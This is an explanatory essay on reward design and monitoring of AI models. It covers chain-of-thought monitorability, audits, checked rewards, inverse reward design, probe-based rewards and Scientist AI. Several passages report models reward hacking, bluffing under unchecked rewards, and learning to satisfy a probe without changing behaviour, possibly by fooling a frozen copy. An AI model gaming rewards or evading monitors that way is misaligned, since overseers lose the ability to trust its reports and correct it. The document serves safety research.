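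OpenAI has nevertheless graded chains of thought by accident. In some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, the automated graders could see the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to decline if training puts enough pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and adds that Anthropic has accidentally graded chains of thought too.

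Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning when graders can't see it. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with reward hacking, a penalty for drifting from the original model was enough to make some models reason honestly and then submit a hack. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether they can rely on the reasoning to monitor the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations of monitorability during training and before deployment.

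Outside assessors provide another kind of separation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and training. Some of their findings will go to the researchers who build the models, who can use them to make corrections. The next model will then need to be measured again.

### Auditing a small sample

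An audit compares a model's predictions with outcomes measured independently of the biased label. In the earlier example, doctors miss 10% of the cases in group A and 50% in group B. If 20% of each group has the disease, doctors record 18% of group A and 10% of group B as ill.

The hospital picks 400 patients at random from those recorded as healthy in each group and gives them all a definitive test. The table shows a typical result.

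| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | 18% | 10% |
| Recorded as healthy and tested | 400 | 400 |
| Cases found by the test | 10 | 44 |
| Estimated share with the disease | 20.1% | 19.9% |
| Estimated share of cases missed | 10% | 50% |
| 95% interval for the share missed | 4–16% | 42–56% |

In group B, the test finds the disease in 11% of the patients recorded as healthy, who make up 90% of the group. That adds 9.9 percentage points to the recorded 10%, so doctors missed about half of all cases.

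The audit therefore gives the hospital the label frequency, the share of cases that doctors catch, which it needs to correct the model's predictions. If doctors mostly miss mild cases, though, the hospital needs separate estimates for mild and severe disease, and each such split requires more tests.

The sample must also be random. If the hospital followed up only the patients the model rated high-risk, it would never test the ones whose risk the model underestimates. The definitive test may also have errors, and some outcomes take years to appear. For an AI system that acts in the world, the worst limitation is probably that a random sample can miss rare failures. If a system does something disastrous in one case in 10,000, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing no such case.

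### Paying for checked and unchecked answers

Developers can also base a reward on real outcomes, but in many tasks they can check only one of two possible answers. For example, an input that makes a program fail proves it has a bug, but passing every test doesn't prove it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that give b for answering "correct", which goes unchecked, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that a checker confirms makes the program fail.

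Suppose the model's attempts to find such an input succeed with probability p. On a buggy program, an honest attempt gets an average reward of pr and a bluff gets b, so training should favour honesty when pr/b is above 1. If half the attempts succeed, the reward for a confirmed bug must be more than twice the reward for the unchecked answer. The threshold is higher early in training, because programs that really are correct also reinforce the answer "correct".

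Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the check itself mattered by comparing it with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on logic puzzles in which a conclusion may or may not follow from given facts. The reward did not penalize the model for falsely claiming that the conclusion followed. The table shows how often the trained models still gave the honest answer when the conclusion didn't follow.

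| Puzzles | pr/b at the start | Trained with the checker | Trained with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs | 0.95 | 68–85% | At most 20% |
| Three-level proofs | 0.92 | 20–47% | At most 0.2% |

The checker rewarded better attempts, so p rose during training, and sometimes pr/b rose above 1 before bluffing took over. Under the lottery, better attempts earned no more than bad ones. Models trained first with a reward for valid proofs only, and then with the harsher reward for the three-level puzzles, ended at 78–82%.

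A real check therefore helps, but it doesn't repair an objective that rewards unchecked claims too heavily. Rewarding the checked answer too heavily also causes errors. In separate tests with program code, at a ratio of 3, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. All these models were small, and most of the code results come from single training runs.

### Treating the reward as evidence

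Audits need measurable outcomes. When a system meets a situation its designers never considered, there may be no outcome yet, and the stated reward may be meaningless. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat the stated reward as evidence about the one its designer intended.

They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. For a candidate true reward w, the probability of the stated reward is proportional to

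exp(β × U),

where U is the value, judged by w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate a probability.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only these kinds of terrain. Later the robot comes to lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. The training maps had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way on them whatever value she had given it. Her reward is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless.

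Suppose the robot loses one point for each step. It can reach the target in six steps by crossing one square of lava or in ten steps by going around it. It assigns equal probability to three possible values for the lava.

| Value of the lava square | Route through the lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

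A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives through it. Averaging over the candidate rewards gives the same result here, because the possibilities that lava is good and that it is bad cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

In their simulations, the robot entered the lava less often with this method than when it followed the stated reward. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting readings for lava, which one classified as grass and the other as a target. The robot went to a target that both sensors classified as a target.

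A harder version of the task replaced the terrain names with 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still helped, but much less when Alice's reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and it sometimes labeled it "target".

Because the robot plans for the worst case, it would avoid the unfamiliar square even if the square contained a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a better system would ask Alice about the square, which would add information that her original reward lacked.

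### When the prior rules out the truth

The method can't find the intended reward if its prior, the probabilities it starts with, leaves that reward out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose the value of a square must be a weighted sum of these amounts. The target is yellow, which is equal parts red and green, and is worth 10 points. Grass is pure green and is worth −2. The weights then have to satisfy

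red + green = 10 and green = −2,

so red must be worth 12. The robot has never seen red lava, but every reward it can consider that fits the training maps makes lava better than the target. Planning for the worst case no longer helps, because the candidates don't disagree. As with the two wrong candidates for a fair coin, the method is certain only because the right answer isn't on its list.

Inverse reward design also assumes that Alice's reward works well where she tested it and that her mistakes aren't biased in one direction. This assumption was false for the hospital that rewarded its triage model for matching intensive-care admissions, because the reward was wrong even for the patients in its records. The method would therefore treat the low ranking of patients over 85 as evidence of what the hospital wanted.

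Writing more reward functions doesn't necessarily correct a wrong objective. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines them as independent evidence of what the designer wants. If the designer overvalues speed in every reward, the combined estimate will too, with more confidence than a single reward would give.

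### Rewarding what a model represents

Training with a reward can make a model give a wrong answer without removing its information about the right one. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's internal activity on the two-level puzzles before reinforcement learning, then applied it to the models that had started to bluff. The probe still gave the two kinds of puzzle different scores. If such information survives, developers might be able to use it to correct the model.

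Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B, an open model. Their method has four steps:

1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims and checks them with web searches.
2. Two probes on Gemma's internal activity learn to find claims and to predict which ones Gemini would reject.
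3. When a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes learn to imitate Gemini's grades for the retractions and corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards Gemma according to those probes, without calling Gemini each time.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate. The full result required generating 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and using the probes to help choose between them.

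The trained model made almost as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't simply become vague. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. But the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and the model failed to fix or retract 42% of those.

Gemini's web searches are the grounding signal in this experiment, and the probes extend them using few resources. Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini to evaluate the result. They checked samples by hand, but a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could affect both the reward and the final score. The experiment doesn't show that probes can correct errors in their own labels. Showing that would require a probe trained on undisputed facts to work on questions where the raters are wrong.

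### Does training on a probe spoil it?

Many researchers object to this kind of training because a model may learn to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour. Developers would then lose a monitoring tool as well as a training signal. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, so losing them could be serious.

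*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the objection by training models so that a probe for harmful or dishonest content stops responding. The objection was right when the probe was fixed. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Training had moved their internal activity to the safe side of the probe's boundary without changing this behaviour.

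The researchers then retrained the probe slightly after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples. This time the model's behaviour changed. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained from scratch could still detect dishonesty. Given one honest and one dishonest example, they ranked the pair correctly 98–99% of the time, compared with 99% for probes on the original model.

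The results for harmful requests were less satisfactory. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". Others often produced broken text, and hardly any refused outright. The probe penalised harmful content but did not define a good answer. The researchers chose which versions to report partly by their scores on the behaviour tests, so the improvements may be somewhat overstated.

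Prasad and colleagues instead protected their reward probes by running them, during training, on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model could change its reward only by changing its text, not by rearranging its internal activity. After training, the reward probes worked equally well on the new model. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar finding by Fel and colleagues (2026), that a probe stays largely reliable if its score is used in training but no gradient passes through it.

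A fixed probe can also become less reliable when the model isn't trained on its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model trained on a coding reward. Refitting the probe raised the score only to 0.792. Developers who monitor a model with probes therefore need fresh labelled examples whether or not the probes are part of the objective.

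The objection is strong against a fixed probe that the model can influence directly, but these experiments show that it doesn't apply to every design. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and limited training. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might teach a model to fool even a frozen copy, for instance by writing false claims in a style the copy associates with true ones. Keeping some probes and labelled examples out of training is a sensible precaution.

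### Estimating what is true

The remaining approach is to train a system to explain raters' judgments instead of trying to please the raters. This could work because raters who reward answers they like also reveal information about themselves. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

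The design is Bayesian. It favours theories that fit the data and are simple, for example in having a short description, and it keeps several when the data don't distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that commits to one explanation can be confidently wrong, which makes it more dangerous.

Suppose 90% of raters say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One theory is that Sydney is the capital and raters are usually right. Another is that Canberra is the capital and most raters share a misconception. The first is simpler, so suppose it starts out favored 10 to 1. Both theories predict the same ratings, so further ratings don't change the odds.

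The system then reads two independent documents that mention where Australia's parliament meets, and both name Canberra. If a document is 19 times as likely to name Canberra under the second theory, the odds become 19 × 19 to 10, or about 36 to 1 in favour of Canberra. A model trained for approval would still get a higher reward for answering "Sydney". Calibrated rewards and confidence targets wouldn't change this if the raters also wrote the answer key.

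The calculation depends on the system considering the right theory. Without the theory of a shared misconception, the system would have to treat the documents as mistakes or coincidences. The calculation also depends on the starting odds. If the misconception theory began at a million to one against, two documents wouldn't be enough.

No computer can consider every possible theory, so a working system would have to approximate these probabilities, probably with a trained network. That network would have its own loss function, and its errors could be systematic. The 2025 proposal argues for a design, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with checkers and probes.

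Even a perfect system of this kind would give the same answers at both hospitals if it had only the X-rays and the radiologists' records. Its advantage is that it could assign some probability to a disease that X-rays don't show, which would give doctors a reason to order the biopsies.
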